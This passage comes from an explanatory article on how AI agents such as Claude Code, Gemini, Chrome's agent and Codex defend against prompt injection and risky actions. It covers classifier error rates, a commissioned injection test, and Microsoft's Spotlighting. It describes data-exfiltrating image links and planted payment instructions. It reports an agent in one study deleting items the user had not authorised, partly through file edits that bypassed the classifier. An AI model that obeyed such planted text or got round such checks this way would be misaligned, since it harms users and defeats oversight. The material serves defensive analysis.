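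Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless ones and miss fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. Adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to 40 but increase the number of dangerous ones missed to about two. The share of blocked actions that are dangerous would rise from about 1% to 17%.

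### What happens after a block

The session continues after the classifier blocks an action. The agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result, and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic says false positives are survivable because the agent can continue after a block, normally with a single retry. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 harmless checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. If every block ended the run, more than half of such runs would be cut short, while retries add only about 0.4% to the average run's work.

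The retry also lowers the share of blocks that must be right for blocking to be worthwhile. If a dangerous action does 100 units of harm and a wrongful block destroys a run worth 50, at least a third of the blocks have to be right. If a wrongful block does only one unit of harm, 1% is enough. In the example above, 17% were right, so the same classifier would do more harm than good if its blocks ended runs, but would be well worth using if they led to retries.

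Bringing in the user after three blocks in a row makes sense because unrelated errors would almost never cause all three. If the chance of wrongly blocking an action is 0.4%, the chance of wrongly blocking any given three is about one in 16 million. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. It will then probably block each alternative for the same reason, so retrying won't help. The rule also stops an agent that keeps pursuing something dangerous.

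The user can approve an action from a list of recently blocked ones, and the agent may then retry it. This gives blocking some of the advantages of quarantine. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Retrying is less useful after a defence blocks an input than after it blocks an action. An agent that can't use one command can often use another, but an invoice it needs may exist only in one email. This may be why Claude Code warns about suspicious inputs and blocks suspicious actions, though Anthropic doesn't give that reason.

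About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't show how many of those refusals were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have a 10% chance of a wrongful refusal.

### The commissioned test of July 2026

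Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 scenarios ten times against each setup. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
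| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The Claude models did very well both with and without auto mode. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it represents about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode could have prevented only about two. The test therefore provides little evidence of how good the probe and classifier are. The Codex figures are more informative, because the attack success rate fell by about 69% between Full Access and Auto-review.

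The attacks were also fixed and had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the test faced attacks designed for a different one. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all such attacks, zero successes would be consistent with up to about 4% of scenarios being able to succeed. Trying each scenario ten times can reveal attacks that work only occasionally, but it doesn't add new kinds of attack.

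Trajectory Labs gave both products the same simple browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. An agent that refused to do anything would also have scored 0%, and Anthropic's article doesn't report how many legitimate tasks either agent completed. Anthropic paid for the comparison and competes with OpenAI, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

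Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier for Anthropic, using real coding sessions with artificial attacks inserted. After Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes a successful attack on auto mode that an outside researcher reported in August 2026.

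### When the user's request is vague

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness: nobody attacks the agent, but the user's request could lead it to make a harmful mistake. They wrote 128 requests to delete old files or code branches, cancel jobs, or restart services. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also contains similar jobs that belong to other people. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode.

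The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions, or 19.8%.

Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't check edits inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it sometimes opened the file where the item was listed and removed the entry. Of the 253 actions, 93 bypassed the classifier this way, and 51 of those were unsafe. The agent was using the tool it had available and wasn't trying to avoid the check.

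But the classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it checked, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones. It was stricter when a request concerned live systems. There, auto mode as a whole wrongly blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2% on less important systems, but it still missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 29.7% without permission checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

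These results don't contradict Anthropic's 0.4% and 17%. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, and more than half of the agent's actions were unsafe, a share that would be very unusual in normal work. They tested one model on simulated systems in spring 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. They also excluded prompt injection, so the 81.0% isn't a miss rate for such attacks.

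The comparison shows how much a detector's error rates depend on the work. Anthropic measured its low false positive rate on its own employees, who presumably know how to phrase requests for Claude Code. A company whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more false positives and more false negatives. Retrying also added errors in the test. When auto mode wrongly blocked a command to restart several services, the agent tried again one service at a time, so one misunderstanding led to several wrongful blocks.

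### Google's filters and confirmations

Google's Gemini assistant can answer questions about a user's email and documents. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check this material for malicious instructions. If every relevant item contains such instructions, Google blocks the whole answer. If only some do, Gemini answers from the rest. The user then sees the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons", according to Google's help page for administrators.

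If an employee asked Gemini which invoices were unpaid, it would leave the printer's email out of its answer. The employee would see from the notice that something was missing, but not which email. Users can report mistakes, but the help page describes no way to release an excluded item, so this is blocking. It does less harm than the blocking in AgentDojo, which ends the whole task, because Gemini can still report the other invoices and the employee can still open the printer's email.

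Google also rewrites Gemini's replies. An attacker who has taken over an assistant can make it include an image whose web address contains the user's private data. When the browser loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Gemini's software therefore doesn't display external images, and it replaces suspicious links with the words "suspicious link removed", so the user can see the change. But this happens after Gemini has read the planted text, and it wouldn't remove a false account number from the reply.

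Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google can change its rules on confirmations, links and combinations of tools from a central system, without retraining a model, so it can respond quickly to a new attack. A central system can also spread a faulty rule just as quickly, as happened to McAfee's customers. Google runs simulated attacks with and without each new defence to measure its effect, but Gavish gives no results.

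Chrome's agent, which clicks and types on websites for the user, has a check much like Claude Code's. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but no raw web content. If it rejects the action, the agent gets feedback and can make a new plan, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

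Google also designed Chrome to withhold from the agent any parts of a page that come from sites unrelated to the task, such as advertisements. This requires no detector, because the content is blocked whether or not it looks suspicious. An injection in an advertisement would not reach the agent, but one in a product review might, because the review is on the site the agent needs. Another classifier checks every page for injections while the agent is planning, and can stop the agent from acting on a page that seems to target it.

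Chrome relies on the user to approve the most serious actions. Its agent asks before opening a banking site or signing in with a saved password, and tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, adds contracts and mass emails to the list. In the invoice example, the transfer to the thief would need the employee's approval, and the employee could stop it only by noticing the changed account number.

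### Microsoft's marks and OpenAI's checks

Microsoft uses a technique called Spotlighting to help a model tell outside text from the user's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced three versions. One puts a marker before and after the outside text. Another puts a special character between words, so that "pay this account" becomes "pay^this^account". The third converts the text into a code that a capable model can read but that looks nothing like ordinary writing. In each case, the developer tells the model not to obey the marked text.

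Spotlighting works as a warning, because everything the attacker wrote still reaches the model, even though the last two versions change the text's appearance. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a defence that makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule one out. Similar marking gave unreliable protection in the AgentDojo comparison. The marks also don't distinguish the printer's genuine request for payment from the thief's.

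Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection detector for developers, flags suspicious content and leaves the developer's application to block it or take some other defensive action. Alerts can also go to security staff at the developer's company, who can compare them with other signs of an attack. Microsoft says the detector's awareness of context reduces false positives but gives no rate, so developers have to test it on real inputs, such as invoices, to learn how many harmless ones it would flag.

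Microsoft also prevents some kinds of harm whether or not it detects an injection. Like Google, it blocks images and some links that could carry private data to an attacker. When Copilot writes an email in Outlook, the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that these steps make a product less convenient.

Microsoft's mail filter is the only measure here that quarantines an input before an agent can read it. Microsoft turned it on by default, but only for customers on certain plans. Another company's agent could read the same email in its own mailbox without this protection.

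OpenAI provides guardrails for developers and has also built an Auto-review mode into Codex. The commissioned test suggests that Auto-review stops many attacks that succeed with Full Access. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how Auto-review reaches its decisions or how often it stops harmless actions, so readers can't use the article to compare how much false positives disrupt work in Codex and Claude Code.

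### When nobody is there to ask

An employee working with Claude Code can answer its permission prompts, but a company may also run the agent from a script at night, when nobody is there to respond. Anthropic originally had these unattended runs end once the classifier had blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Under the current rule in *Permission modes*, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

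Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices overnight and the classifier wrongly blocks every attempt to pay a printing company. Under the old rule, the agent would stop, and every supplier further down the list would go unpaid. The new rule lets it pay the other suppliers and leave the printing company's invoice until morning.

The new rule gives up some protection if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can keep trying. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three attempts and 98% in 20. The real chances should be lower, since the classifier will often judge similar attempts the same way. But during an overnight run, nobody is there to return to the keyboard after the third block, when they might notice the attack.

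When Claude Code runs without a user, it usually refuses any action it can't get approved. If a script starts it without choosing a mode, it begins in Manual mode, and Anthropic says it then denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for something to approve it. The dontAsk setting refuses any action that would normally bring up a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code also refuses an action if Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict on it.

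Claude Code normally asks the user the first time an agent in auto mode tries to read a file outside its working folders. In an unattended run, it skips the question and allows the read, unless someone has already blocked such reads. This avoids stalling the run, but it lets the agent read private files that an employee might have refused to share. The classifier would then have to catch any attempt to send them elsewhere.

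An unattended system also has to make sure that approvals come from a person. Matins (2026), a digest of software updates, describes a fault in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if someone had typed them, so these messages could approve a waiting action. Anthropic fixed this in June 2026, and Claude Code now treats them only as notifications.

The developer lets companies supply a program that answers permission requests, and a company that wants a person to decide can use this option. The program could send an employee on duty the printer's account number alongside the one in the company's records, and refuse the payment if nobody replied in time. That would restore quarantine, though the employee would be judging the invoice on a phone at night. Chrome's agent avoids the problem by leaving payments to the user, so it can collect and compare invoices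 but can't finish an overnight payment run alone.

An administrator reviews mail in Microsoft's quarantine, so the review can happen even though the employee who started the agent has gone home. But unless it happens during the night, the agent will finish its run without any sign that the printer sent an invoice.
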